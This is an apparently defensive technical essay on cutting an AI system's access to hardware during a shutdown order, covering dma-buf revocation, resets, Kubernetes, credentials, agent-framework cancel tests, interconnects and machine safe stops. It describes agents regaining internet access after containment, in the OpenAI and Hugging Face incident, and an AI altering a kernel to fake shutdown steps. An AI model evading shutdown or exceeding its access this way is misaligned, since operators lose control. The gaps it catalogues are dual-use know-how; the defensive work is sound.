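Linux lets one driver share a buffer of memory with another through a mechanism called dma-buf. An accelerator's driver might lend part of its memory to a network card so that the card can send results directly. Revoking the loan takes longer than one might expect, as Romanovsky (2026), in *dma-buf: Add dma_buf_attach_revocable()*, sets out in a proposed addition to the kernel:

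1. The lender refuses any new mappings of the buffer.
2. It tells every borrower that the existing mappings are no longer valid.
3. It waits for operations in progress to finish. Until they do, borrowers may read and write the buffer as before.
4. It waits for each borrower to remove its mapping. Until then, a borrower's hardware may still read the memory speculatively and discard what it reads, but it must not write.

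The call that carries out the second step returns immediately, while the borrowers may still have full access, so the lender can't take its return as confirmation that access has been revoked. The last wait can also go on indefinitely, because some borrowing drivers ignore the notice and keep their mapping until a program tells them to release it. If that program belongs to the AI system, the system controls when the revocation finishes.

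Romanovsky's patch lets a lender refuse such borrowers from the start. Christian König, another kernel developer, objected that this was "seriously not going to fly", because the borrower alone controls when it gives the mapping back. Jason Gunthorpe replied that the patch isn't meant to change that. It only separates drivers that declare they will release the mapping within a bounded time from drivers that do not.

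Gunthorpe's answer seems right but incomplete for an operator. The patch doesn't specify how long the bounded time is, and it checks only that the borrowing driver has a function for handling the notice, not that the function works. An operator who needs a time limit has to measure one for the particular pair of drivers.

Pranjal Shrivastava pointed out that refusing borrowers would stop many network cards with remote memory access from borrowing memory from devices under VFIO. Gunthorpe answered that cards able to handle changing mappings would still work, and that support for the others would depend on their hardware. According to the kernel log in *driver api*, Linux added some of that support in April 2026, when its remote-memory code gained support for revocable buffers of this kind. One driver, irdma, uses it.

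The same mechanism can now share a device's registers. *vfio/pci: Add mmap() for DMABUFs* (Evans, 2026) proposes letting a main process give other processes access to only the parts of a device they need, and forcibly revoke that access. Otherwise, the main process would have to share its handle for the whole device, a handle that *vfio/pci: Support mmap() of a VFIO DMABUF* (Evans, 2026) calls "omnipotent".

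This would suit an operator who runs the main process and gives the AI system only a borrowed range. The operator could then use one command to remove a register mapping from a running process, which is otherwise difficult on Linux. If the AI system ran the main process, this would not help, and the operator would have to end that process. That works because closing every handle for the device also revokes everything lent from it, according to *vfio/pci: Add mmap() for DMABUFs*.

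Linux already revokes these buffers temporarily while it resets a device, after which they can work again. An operator who only resets the device may therefore give the borrowers their access back. *vfio/pci: Permanently revoke a DMABUF on request* (Evans, 2026) proposes permanent revocation, which would guarantee that nobody can map the buffer again and that existing mappings no longer work. Kernel developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026, when Tian (2026) replied to the fifth version.

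### When the device disappears under an open handle

Removing a device from Linux while a program still has it open can crash the kernel. If the driver has freed its records of the device, the program's next request makes the kernel use memory that now holds something else. Developers keep finding such faults, and OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026) lists a fix for one that affected vibrating game controllers and similar devices when a program held them open after their driver was removed.

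Crashing the server is a poor way to end access because it can destroy evidence, and a device with bus mastering enabled may keep transferring data after the kernel has stopped.

Tzung-Bi Shih proposed a general remedy, called revocable, in 2025. Kernel code requests a short-lived reference each time it uses a device's records. Once the device has gone, every new request fails, and the driver waits for the existing references to end before freeing anything. Greg Kroah-Hartman accepted the code for Linux 7.0 but removed it in February 2026, after Johan Hovold complained that it contained races and that nothing in the kernel used it yet (Corbet, 2026, *The reverting of revocable*).

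The disagreement was partly about design. Gunthorpe thought it was dangerous to let code try to reach a device that might already be gone. He preferred to keep the device from disappearing until each driver operation ends. Kroah-Hartman pointed to a similar mechanism that already works in the part of the kernel written in Rust, though developers had to fix a race in related code in June 2025, according to *History log of /linux/rust/kernel/revocable.rs*.

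Shih (2026) later submitted an eleventh version, *drivers/base: Introduce revocable*, which includes real uses of the interface. One is in the code for general-purpose input and output pins, which often switch relays and other simple hardware. Shih quotes a message in which Bartosz Golaszewski, who maintains that code, liked the new interface and thought it worth adding for Linux 7.2. But the list of changes that Golaszewski submitted that June, *gpio updates for v7.2-rc1* (2026), does not include the conversion of the pin code to the new interface.

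Revocable protects the kernel from bugs in its own code. It would not give an operator a new command, but removing a device would become a safer way to make open handles fail. Until drivers adopt something like it, an operator should end the programs that have a device open before removing the device. If the operator can't end them, they should expect some drivers to fail.

### Resetting the device

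A function-level reset restarts one function of a PCIe card without affecting the link or the card's other functions. It clears the function's settings and discards its queued and running work, so it belongs in the procedure even after the device has lost access to memory.

Whether a reset erases the accelerator's own memory depends on the product and how the operator has set it up. In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the owner of the server, the reset "resets and scrubs the GPU", according to NVIDIA. The GPU requires this before it will start a new protected session. NVIDIA's statement covers only that mode of its own products. An operator should not assume that an ordinary reset on another accelerator either erases the model weights or preserves them for investigators.

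Some devices do not recover from a reset. *Bug Bounty* (Trifonov, 2025) describes this happening at CloudRift, a GPU rental company, with NVIDIA's RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards. After days of normal use, a card would stop responding when a virtual machine started or ended. Linux waited for the card's outstanding requests, then logged that it was "performing function level reset anyway". It checked the card at increasing intervals and gave up after 65 seconds. Shortly afterwards, one of the server's processor cores was stuck for 26 seconds.

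The failed card still looked healthy. Linux listed it as fully powered on with its driver attached, and its error counters were all at zero. Some of this information was probably left over from before the failure. When CloudRift read the card's settings directly, every byte came back as all ones, which typically happens when no device responds on the bus.

Neither scanning the bus again nor attaching NVIDIA's own driver helped; only restarting the whole server did. CloudRift's H100, B200 and older RTX 4090 cards did not have this problem. CloudRift offered a reward for a fix and paid it for a workaround published on the website Level1Techs. NVIDIA acknowledged the fault, and some users reported that a newer driver fixed it. The episode is therefore little evidence of how often current cards fail, but it is a realistic example of a failed reset.

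An unresponsive card may have stopped all work, but the operator cannot confirm that by querying it. The operator should cut off every device on the server before resetting any of them, because a failed reset can tie up the kernel, which could delay cutting off the remaining devices.

### Keeping memory for investigators

A careful operator pauses after the transfers in progress have ended and before any reset. At that point the programs are frozen, the devices cannot reach the server's memory, and the evidence in that memory is still intact.

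Copying one terabyte of a server's memory to storage at 2 gigabytes a second takes 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. To save the copy, the operator must keep a disk or network card working that the AI system has never been able to use.

Copying the accelerator's memory is harder, because the fast way uses the DMA that the operator has just turned off. The processor can often read that memory through the same kind of mapping it uses for registers, but much more slowly. At 100 megabytes a second, copying 80 gigabytes would take over 13 minutes. In NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, copying the memory may be impossible, since the GPU blocks even developers' diagnostic tools.

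The accelerator may keep computing during the copying, and it may still be able to exchange data over NVLink. If the order is to end the use of the accelerator, it remains unfulfilled until that use stops. A reasonable compromise is to reset the accelerators early, losing the contents of their memory, and spend more time copying the server's main memory, which is more likely to show what the agent was doing.

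An immediate power cut is better if the AI system could do serious harm during a careful cut, unless the server controls a machine that needs a controlled stop. It is also better if the AI system may have gained administrator rights on the host, because every step before the power cut relies on the host's kernel. An AI system that had altered the kernel could make those steps appear to succeed without carrying them out. A copy of memory made through that kernel would also be doubtful evidence.

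### When to stop waiting

People tend to give a stalled command a little longer, particularly if the alternative is to interrupt other people's work. It helps to fix the limit beforehand. If the order allows a time $D$, a power cut takes a time $P$ from command to effect, and the operator wants a margin $m$, the power cut has to begin no later than

$$t = D - P - m$$

after the order. With 30 seconds allowed, 5 seconds for the power cut and a margin of 5 seconds,

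$$t = 30 - 5 - 5 = 20\ \text{seconds}.$$

An operator with CloudRift's stuck card would therefore give up on the reset within 20 seconds of the order, although Linux would keep trying for much longer. The operator can retry a failed step if the retry fits into the 20 seconds. Disabling the card's PCIe port is also worth trying in that time, because it disturbs fewer people than cutting off the whole server. But it leaves the card powered and possibly computing, so it is enough only if the order concerns what the card can reach.

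The operator should stop waiting before the limit in two cases. The first is when a device's registers read as all ones, because further commands are unlikely to reach it. The second is when access returns after the operator has removed it, such as when bus mastering comes back on after the device no longer has a driver. Something the operator has not identified is then still granting access, and repeating the procedure gives it more time.

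The operator should force the power off through the management controller or a remotely controlled power switch. In a normal shutdown or reboot, the operating system first tries to stop its drivers, and the stuck driver may block that too, as it did in the guest Red Hat tested. The operator should also set the server to stay off when power returns, because many servers start up again by default, and any agent service the operator had no time to disable would start with them.

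## Cutting access across a cluster

Setting a server to stay off stops the agent from restarting there, but in a cluster another server may start it instead. A cluster is a group of servers that share work, and a program called the scheduler assigns each job to a server. If a server stops responding, the scheduler normally restarts its jobs on healthy servers. It cannot distinguish a failed server from one the operator deliberately cut off.

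Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, runs programs in units called pods. If a server stops reporting, Kubernetes marks it unreachable in about a minute and, by default, waits five more minutes before ordering its pods deleted. For most long-running services, it then creates replacements on other servers. The deletion order cannot reach a server with no network connection, so the old pods may keep running. An operator who starts by disconnecting the agent's server could therefore have two copies of the agent running about six minutes later, including one with full network access.

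The operator should therefore deal with the systems that the machines share before dealing with each machine.

| Step | What can happen if the operator leaves it until later |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the scheduler and the AI system's credentials | Stopped jobs restart on other servers, and the agent submits new ones |
| 2. Isolate the network | The agent sends work or passwords to machines outside the cluster |
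| 3. Withdraw remote-memory keys and interconnect partitions | Servers that are still running read or change the memory of servers whose programs have stopped |
| 4. Cut each server | Work already loaded on the accelerators continues |

### Withdrawing a device in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, deleting a pod is rarely enough, because most pods belong to a larger object that creates replacements. The operator has to suspend that object or set its number of copies to zero. Setting the pod quota to zero for the agent's part of the cluster also helps, because Kubernetes rejects new pods there, no matter what tries to create them.

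The operator can also withdraw the accelerator itself. Under dynamic resource allocation, the newer of Kubernetes' two ways of assigning devices, each server publishes a list of its devices. A job submits a claim for the kind of device it needs, and the scheduler allocates a particular one. To withdraw a device, the operator adds a taint, a mark that tells Kubernetes to keep jobs away from it:

1. A taint with the effect "NoSchedule" stops the scheduler from allocating the device to any new claim. Jobs that already have the device keep it.
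2. A taint with the effect "NoExecute" also makes Kubernetes delete the pods that are using the device.
3. Software on the server asks each pod's programs to exit and, after a grace period of 30 seconds by default, kills them.
4. The device's driver releases the device. It would now be free for another job, but the taint still prevents the scheduler from allocating it.

A claim can include a toleration, which exempts it from a taint. Tolerations are useful for maintenance programs, but a claim that tolerates every taint would also stay in effect through a shutdown. The operator can set a rule in advance that rejects claims tolerating the shutdown taint, and should prevent the AI system's account from removing taints. Device taints are a fairly recent feature, so the operator must also check that the cluster has them turned on.

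Device plugins, the older method, can report a device as unhealthy. The scheduler then stops assigning that device, but a pod that already has it continues to use it, so the operator has to delete the pod separately.

The thirty-second grace period is a long time to give an agent that knows it is being stopped, but the operator can shorten it to one second. Forced deletion removes the pod from Kubernetes' records without waiting for the server to confirm that the programs have ended, so a pod that is no longer listed may still be using the accelerator.

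Some programs can use a device without a claim. A privileged container may have access to all of its server's device files, and a server can start "static" pods from a local file without the central scheduler. The operator has to find these containers and pods on the servers themselves.

Operators of other schedulers need to take the same care with commands that sound final. In Slurm, which is common on research clusters, setting a server to "drain" lets its current jobs finish. Setting it to "down" kills them but may return them to the queue, from which they can start on another server. The operator should hold or cancel the jobs first.

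### Credentials that keep working

The AI system may also have credentials that let it submit jobs or use storage and outside services. Disabling its account stops it from getting new credentials, but many services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If tokens last an hour, access can continue for up to an hour after the operator disables the account. Changing the signing key invalidates the tokens sooner, but it also logs out everyone else whose token depends on that key.

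Some services check permissions only at startup, and joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries warns about this weakness. After disabling the account, the operator has to restart these services or clear their stored permission decisions.

Cutting off one agent's access is much easier if each agent has its own identity, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends. If 50 agents share one account, the operator has to either stop all 50 or leave that agent's credentials working.

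### Agent frameworks that report a stop too early

An agent framework usually has its own cancel command, which is attractive on a shared cluster because it stops one agent without disrupting other jobs. Khan tested whether an action could still take effect after the framework reported to its caller that the run was cancelled.

Each test program contained a tool that added one line to a log, which represented an irreversible action such as sending a payment. Khan cancelled the run while the tool was working and checked whether the line appeared afterwards. No AI model took part, and Khan decided before each test what would count as a failure, so the results depend only on the framework. The table shows whether the action still happened after a cancellation or a timeout.

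| Framework and version | After cancellation, tool on a separate thread | After cancellation, asynchronous tool | After a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No result given | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Yes | No result given | No, but the action happened before the late timeout report |
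| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

In the Python frameworks, whether cancelling a tool stopped it depended on how its author had written it. An asynchronous tool regularly hands control back to the framework, which can stop it then, but a tool on a separate thread keeps running. In the JavaScript version, even the asynchronous tool kept running. An operator can't tell from the cancel button which kind of tool is running.

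Khan also tried Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A tool that sent Temporal regular heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped. The same tool without heartbeats completed its action after the caller had received notice of the cancellation.

Khan ranks these failures as less severe than failures of approval controls because each affects only one action in progress. That is reasonable for a single agent, but if an operator cancels 1,000 agents at once, up to 1,000 actions could still go through. In the study's best-known result, an action went ahead in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models while a person was still deciding whether to approve something, so this figure is not a failure rate for cancellation.

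*Airlock* (2026), a proposal for containing groups of agents, compares the controls of several frameworks and concludes that stopping work under way mostly depends on the software's cooperation, and that only killing a process forces it to stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after a cancellation.

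Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every action before it takes effect and refuses those from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure the tests had found, added about a millisecond to each write, and could admit about 12,000 actions a second. SoundGate works only if every action passes through it. Khan enforces this for ordinary network traffic but does not claim to cover shared files or shared memory, so an operator would have to cut off remote memory access separately.

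Queues need to be handled separately because they can outlast every agent. Zhu and Wang point out that a proposed task can often be discarded, but one that a service has accepted may already be saved in its queue. The operator should pause the programs that take work from the queue before deleting the agent's entries. Otherwise, one of those programs may pick up the next entry while the operator is still searching.

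Restarting agents after a mistaken shutdown can repeat their actions. LangGraph resumes an interrupted step from its beginning, so an agent that sent a payment early in the step could send it again. According to *Airlock*, replaying a CrewAI run from a saved point repeats every later task. The operator should compare the agent's saved state with the records of outside services before resuming.

### Cutting the link between the agent and its model

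The agent's software often runs on the operator's cluster while another company runs the model. The operator can block the agent's use of the model, called inference, at the connection between the two, even without control over the model's accelerators.

The NCSC's interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 20 August 2026, recommends separating the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the inference service where possible. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC thinks halting an agent immediately may take more than stopping its process. The NCSC suggests controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the model's infrastructure.

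How useful it is to cut the network connection depends on what the agent can already reach. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists the NCSC's four levels of restriction. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, and at level 2 only an approved list of destinations. At level 3 it can reach only the model's service, so blocking that one connection leaves it with no outside help. Level 4, the strictest for everyday use, allows no external connections, and the model runs inside the sandbox, the closed environment that contains the agent. Cutting the outside network therefore does not separate the agent from its model, and the operator has to cut off access to the local accelerators directly.

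At levels 1 and 2, blocking one provider's addresses may not be enough, because the agent might have an account with another provider. It is safer to block all outbound traffic except on the separate connection the operator uses to manage the servers. NVIDIA's Sentry can enforce this block from outside the agent's processor.

A new firewall rule may not cut off connections that are already open, because many firewalls check a connection when it opens and then let its traffic through. In Kubernetes, whether a changed network policy breaks existing connections depends on the network plugin. The operator should close existing connections explicitly or disable the network ports on the switch.

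The provider may also have work for the agent stored or running on its own machines, which doesn't need the operator's network. Some providers accept batches of requests that can take up to a day to process, and some run tools or whole agents. The operator has to revoke the account's keys, then ask the provider to cancel stored jobs and suspend the account. Agreeing on an emergency contact beforehand helps, since the ordinary support desk may not recognise the request as urgent.

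A provider that receives the shutdown order can refuse the agent's requests, but it has no control over a script that the agent left running on a customer's cluster. The provider and the customer both have to act, because neither can do the other's part.

### Remote memory and interconnects

Isolating the cluster from the internet leaves its servers connected to each other. Many AI clusters use remote memory access. To use it, a program registers a range of memory with its server's network card, receives a key and gives the key to a program on another server. The second server's card includes the key in each request, and the first server's card then reads or writes the memory itself.

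Freezing an agent's processes does not stop these transfers, so any server with a connection and a key can still access the memory those processes registered. This continues the AI system's access and could also spoil the evidence, because another machine might change the frozen memory while investigators are copying it.

The server that offered the memory withdraws a key by cancelling the registration, and its card then rejects requests that use the key. On Linux, killing the program that registered the memory normally has the same effect. Cancelling the registrations on the AI system's own servers stops others from reading those servers' memory. The AI system may also have keys to memory on a storage server or another team's machines, so the operator has to have those registrations cancelled too, which only those machines can do.

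If there are too many registrations to trace, the operator can cut the connections that carry the requests. InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, divides its machines into partitions. Each ordinary data packet carries a partition key, and the receiving card rejects packets from partitions it does not belong to. A program called the subnet manager controls partition membership. Removing the AI system's servers from every partition they share with other machines stops remote memory access between those servers and the other machines, even if memory keys remain. The subnet manager should run on a machine that the AI system has never been able to administer. If the operator doubts that it does, disabling the servers' switch ports is simpler and easier to check.

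Accelerator interconnects may need to be cut separately from the network. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, for example, NVLink connects 72 GPUs across 18 trays, each a server with its own operating system. A GPU in one tray can use memory in another without going through a network card, so disabling every network port would leave this path open.

Management software can divide the rack's GPUs into partitions that cannot reach each other over NVLink. If the AI system has a partition to itself, the operator can remove it without affecting other jobs. But if the whole rack is one partition, the operator may have to stop everyone's work before dividing it. The operator can't rely on stopping the management software instead, because the switches may keep the routes it has already given them.

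The operator still has to cut access on each server to stop its GPUs computing, and should do this on many servers at once. If each server takes 20 seconds, cutting access on 1,000 servers one after another would take more than five and a half hours. Doing 100 at a time would take 200 seconds.

### How quickly OpenAI ended access in July 2026

Containment can take much longer in practice than in a worked example, as it did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's published timeline, by 8 July 2026 the company had rebuilt Artifactory, an internal service that stores software packages, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access controls. The timeline lists the agents regaining internet access through Artifactory under the same date. Revoking their credentials had not blocked this route because Artifactory itself could still reach the internet.

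According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began revoking another set of affected credentials on 19 July, 11 days after the first attempt at containment and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke the Hugging Face credentials it had found, and learned that they had already been revoked.

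Disabling a credential usually takes seconds or minutes, so most of this delay seems to have come from working out what had happened. Hugging Face did not wait for OpenAI, which also helped. A company can revoke its credentials without knowing whose agent took them.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now restrict network access in its tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes. That would be much faster than several days, but it is still almost 29 times as long as the 63 seconds in the lease example, and those 30 minutes would pass before anyone gave a shutdown order.

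### When one server in a thousand fails

A method that nearly always works on one server can easily fail somewhere in a large cluster. Suppose the operator cuts 1,000 servers, each cut works 99.9 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance that every cut works is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%.$$

On average, one server keeps its access. There is about a 37 per cent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. For a single method to have a 99 per cent chance of cutting off every server, it would have to work 99.999 per cent of the time on each server.

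A second method can achieve this without being nearly as good. If it works 99 per cent of the time and its failures are independent of the first method's, both fail on a given server once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of cutting all 1,000 becomes

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.01)^{1000} \approx 99\%.$$

The operator should apply the second method to every server, because a failure of the first may go unnoticed.

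Now suppose that one in ten of the first method's failures has a cause that also defeats the second. Both then fail on a given server with probability

$$0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.000109,$$

and the chance of cutting all 1,000 falls to about 90 per cent. The risk of missing at least one server has grown from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, although neither method has become less reliable on its own.

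This calculation still assumes that each server fails separately, but a shared cause can affect the whole cluster. Suppose both methods use the same login service, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the service is down when the order comes. If it is down, neither method works and all 1,000 servers keep running, so the operator has at most a 98 per cent chance of success, however good the methods are. An engineer can unplug one leftover server by hand, but unplugging 1,000 could take days.

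Facebook's outage of October 2021 is an example of several failures with a shared cause. A faulty maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from each other. According to the company's account, engineers then found that both the ordinary network and the out-of-band network were unavailable, and many internal tools had stopped working. They had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours. An operator who isolates a cluster's network could cause a similar lockout if the tools for the remaining steps depend on that network.

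One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls must be independent of one another. The two methods of cutting access across a cluster need separate logins, networks and name servers, and one method should work from a control room without relying on any of these.

Having fewer things to cut also improves the odds of cutting them all. If each rack holds eight servers and has one power switch, the operator needs 125 successful cuts instead of 1,000. If each switch works 99.9 per cent of the time, all 125 work about 88 per cent of the time, but each one that fails leaves eight servers on.

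### Other users, cooling and the power grid

The largest side effect of a site-wide cut is usually the loss of other people's work. Shared storage may also need repair if it loses power while writing, and services elsewhere may depend on the cluster without its operator knowing. Keeping the riskiest AI systems on separate racks and storage would avoid much of this but leave some capacity unused.

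Cooling has to outlast the servers. Suppose a liquid-cooled rack draws 120 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 100 kilograms of water. If the building's cooling stops while the servers keep running, the water warms by

$$\frac{120\ \text{kJ/s}}{100\ \text{kg} \times 4.2\ \text{kJ/(kg °C)}} \approx 0.29\ \text{°C per second},$$

or about 17 °C in a minute. The chips would probably slow down or switch themselves off before suffering much damage, but this is a bad way to find out. The operator should cut the servers first and leave the pumps on until the equipment has cooled. A switch that cuts power to the whole building may stop the pumps while batteries keep some servers running.

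A sudden drop in a cluster's power use affects the electricity grid because supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in the eastern United States dropped off the grid within about a minute and a half. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability in the United States and Canada, traced the event to a failed lightning arrester on a high-voltage line. Automatic attempts to restore the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. In response, the data centres' own protection systems switched them to backup power, and some stayed on it until staff reconnected them by hand.

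With less demand, the grid's frequency rose from the normal 60 hertz to 60.047, and the voltage rose to as much as 7 per cent above nominal. Grid operators had to disconnect equipment that supports the voltage. There was no blackout, which is evidence that a large grid can survive suddenly losing 1,500 megawatts of demand. But the operators had not expected the loss, and the outcome could have been worse with a larger loss or a weaker local network.

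Most shutdown orders would involve far less power. A server with eight accelerators may draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them would draw about 10 megawatts, less than one per cent of the load lost in 2024. Cutting power to 100,000 such servers at once would remove about 1,000 megawatts of load, so an operator of that size should agree a procedure with the grid company in advance.

The operator can cut power to the servers in blocks. Ten blocks of 100 megawatts, cut 30 seconds apart, would take four and a half minutes from the first cut to the last. The first block can include the most dangerous system's servers, so that the delay affects only less urgent machines. But isolating the network may reduce the load before the operator cuts any power, because the accelerators in a training run soon stall when they cannot exchange results. The operator has to include that drop in the plan.

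Switching the site to its own generators, as the data centres did in 2024, would not reduce the disturbance to the grid, which would still lose the same load. Large batteries could help by charging from the grid as the servers stop, so that the operator could cut power to the servers at once while demand on the grid falls over several minutes. Without batteries, the operator and the grid company have to decide beforehand how many megawatts may be cut at once, and how dangerous an AI system would have to be before the operator exceeds that limit.

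## Sensors, motors and machines that need a controlled stop

A server that suddenly loses power may lose data, but it rarely injures anyone. A machine that lifts, moves or heats things can be more dangerous without power than with it. If an AI system controls a machine like that, the operator has to end the system's access without dropping a load or crashing a vehicle.

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition in which a machine can remain without harming people or equipment. For many machines, this means standing still with the power off. Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019) assume this safe state in the circuit examples of *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, and cover the exceptions separately. The table gives four cases where the assumption is wrong or incomplete.

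| Machine | What can happen if power goes at once | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Hoist or robot arm with a raised load | The load falls, if only the motor was holding it | The load rests on a support, or a mechanical brake holds it |
| Moving vehicle | It coasts, perhaps without powered steering or brakes, or stops in traffic | Stationary, with the brakes on, away from other traffic |
| Drone in flight | It falls | On clear ground, with the rotors stopped |
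| Process that needs cooling | Heat builds up after the pumps stop | The heat source is off, and cooling continues until the process can stay cool without it |

In the last case, the pumps have to keep running under someone else's control after the AI system loses its access to them.

Reaching a safe state can also take longer than the order allows for ending access. A drone 100 metres up that descends at 3 metres a second needs 33 seconds to land. If its motors lost power 30 seconds after the order, it would fall the last 10 metres. But another controller could take over from the AI system in a fraction of a second. It therefore makes sense to set a short limit for ending the AI system's access and a longer one for reaching the safe state.

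A raised load needs something other than the motor to hold it. In most mechanical brakes, springs press the brake shut and power holds it open, so losing power applies the brake. Brakes wear, so Werner and colleagues recommend regularly running the motor against the closed brake at 1.3 times the largest torque the load can produce. At least once a year, someone should also measure how far the moving load travels after the brake closes.

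A machine can still hold dangerous energy after its electricity is cut. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, written for US workplace inspectors, lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the places where it can remain. It also warns that a leaking hydraulic line can lose pressure and drop a robot arm on a worker.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the international standard for machines' electrical equipment (usually called IEC 60204-1), defines the three categories of stop that machine designers use. Most modern motors run from a drive, the electronics that power the motor and control its speed, and many drives have a built-in function for each category. The examples are from Werner and colleagues.

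| Category | What happens | Drive function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motor loses power immediately | Safe torque off | Someone opens a guard, and the motor can coast to a halt without danger |
| 1 | The motor brakes under power, then loses power once it has stopped | Safe stop 1 | A heavy centrifuge goes out of balance |
| 2 | The motor brakes under power and keeps its power | Safe stop 2 | A machine tool has to hold its exact position while someone measures the workpiece |

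Safe torque off prevents the drive from supplying any power that could turn the motor. Many drives do this by blocking the pulses that switch their power transistors. The motor then coasts, and the function doesn't check when the motor comes to rest. High voltage may remain at the motor's terminals, so an electrician still has to isolate the machine before working on it. The drive's electronics may also stay on and keep reporting the motor's position, which the AI system could read unless someone also cuts that channel.

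A category 0 stop removes power fastest, but it isn't always the safest option. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, one of the company's robot arms can leave its programmed path during a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path until it stops moving. If a person or a fragile object is close to that path, the slower category 1 stop may be better.

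A category 1 stop relies on the drive working properly for a short time after the stop command. In one version, the drive has a fixed time to brake the motor before safe torque off takes effect. Nothing monitors the braking during that time, and Werner and colleagues warn that a faulty drive could let the motor keep running or even speed up. In another version, the drive monitors how quickly the motor slows and removes the torque as soon as something goes wrong. Werner and colleagues consider this version essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tonnes and could break loose.

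A category 2 stop can hold a load still while a brake closes. It can also be the right long-term state for a machine that must stay powered, provided the AI system can no longer command the motor.

### How far away people have to be

A stop protects people only if the machine has stopped before they can reach it. ISO 13855, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the distance between a dangerous machine and the device that detects someone approaching, such as a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when a person breaks one. The formula used to be

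$$S = K \times T + C,$$

where $S$ is the distance, $K$ is the person's speed, $T$ is the total time the machine takes to stop, and $C$ is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the device detects them.

The 2024 edition changed the formula. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives it as

$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

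According to Controls, Drives & Automation, $D_{DS}$ is the new name for $C$, though designers now calculate it in more detail. $Z$ is a further allowance for factors such as measurement errors and weakening brakes. The speed $K$ is 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a moving arm.

Suppose a machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, counted from the moment the light curtain detects someone. A person walking towards it covers

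$$1{,}600 \times 0.5 = 800\ \text{millimetres}$$

in that time, so the light curtain has to be 800 millimetres away plus the allowances. If those came to 200 millimetres, the total would be one metre. At the speed for a moving arm, the 800 would become 1,000, but Pilz explains that designers may use the walking speed when the higher one gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres.

Cutting the power to carry out a shutdown order may change the stopping time, $T$. If the machine normally brakes in 0.5 seconds but coasts for 3 seconds without power, a person could walk 4.8 metres before it stopped. Someone who crossed the light curtain just as the power was cut could reach the machine in about 0.6 seconds, 2.4 seconds before it stopped. The light curtain would have worked correctly, but it would be much too close to the machine. The operator should therefore measure the stopping time using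 the same kind of stop as the shutdown. Pilz says designers who measure it take the longest of ten measurements.

Machines that travel need more room, because they keep approaching the person while they brake. The 2024 edition adds a term for this. For example, if a vehicle moving at one metre a second takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a halt in 0.4 seconds, it travels

$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 - \frac{2{,}500}{2} \times 0.4^2 = 300\ \text{millimetres},$$

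where 2,500 is its deceleration in millimetres per second squared. The required distance rises from 800 to 1,100 millimetres, plus the allowances.

The distances in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) apply only to people aged 14 and over and do not cover running, jumping or falling. The standard also excludes loads that fall under gravity, which need a brake or a support no matter how far away people are.

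### What an emergency stop does and leaves undone

Many machines already have an emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, sets out how it has to behave:

- One human action sets it off, and it has to work at all times and in every operating mode.
- It overrides all the machine's other functions, but must not interfere with protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire.
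- It stops dangerous movement without creating new hazards, so that nobody has to weigh up the consequences before pressing it.
- It stays in force until a person resets it. Until then, start commands have no effect on whatever it stopped.

Werner and colleagues add that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, so the motor always loses power in the end. A machine with a raised load therefore needs a mechanical brake.

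These rules suit a shutdown order because the person carrying it out may know little about the machine and have no time to ask. But an emergency stop only ends movement and doesn't cut off the AI system's access. The cameras may keep sending pictures, and once someone resets the button, the AI system may be able to command the motors again. The operator has to cut the camera and motor connections separately.

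An emergency stop button may also stop only part of a line of machines. Normally it should cover the whole machine, but ISO 13850 allows smaller areas where stopping everything would create further dangers or disrupt production unnecessarily. If an AI system controls three linked machines, the operator needs to know, before a shutdown order comes, which buttons stop which machines.

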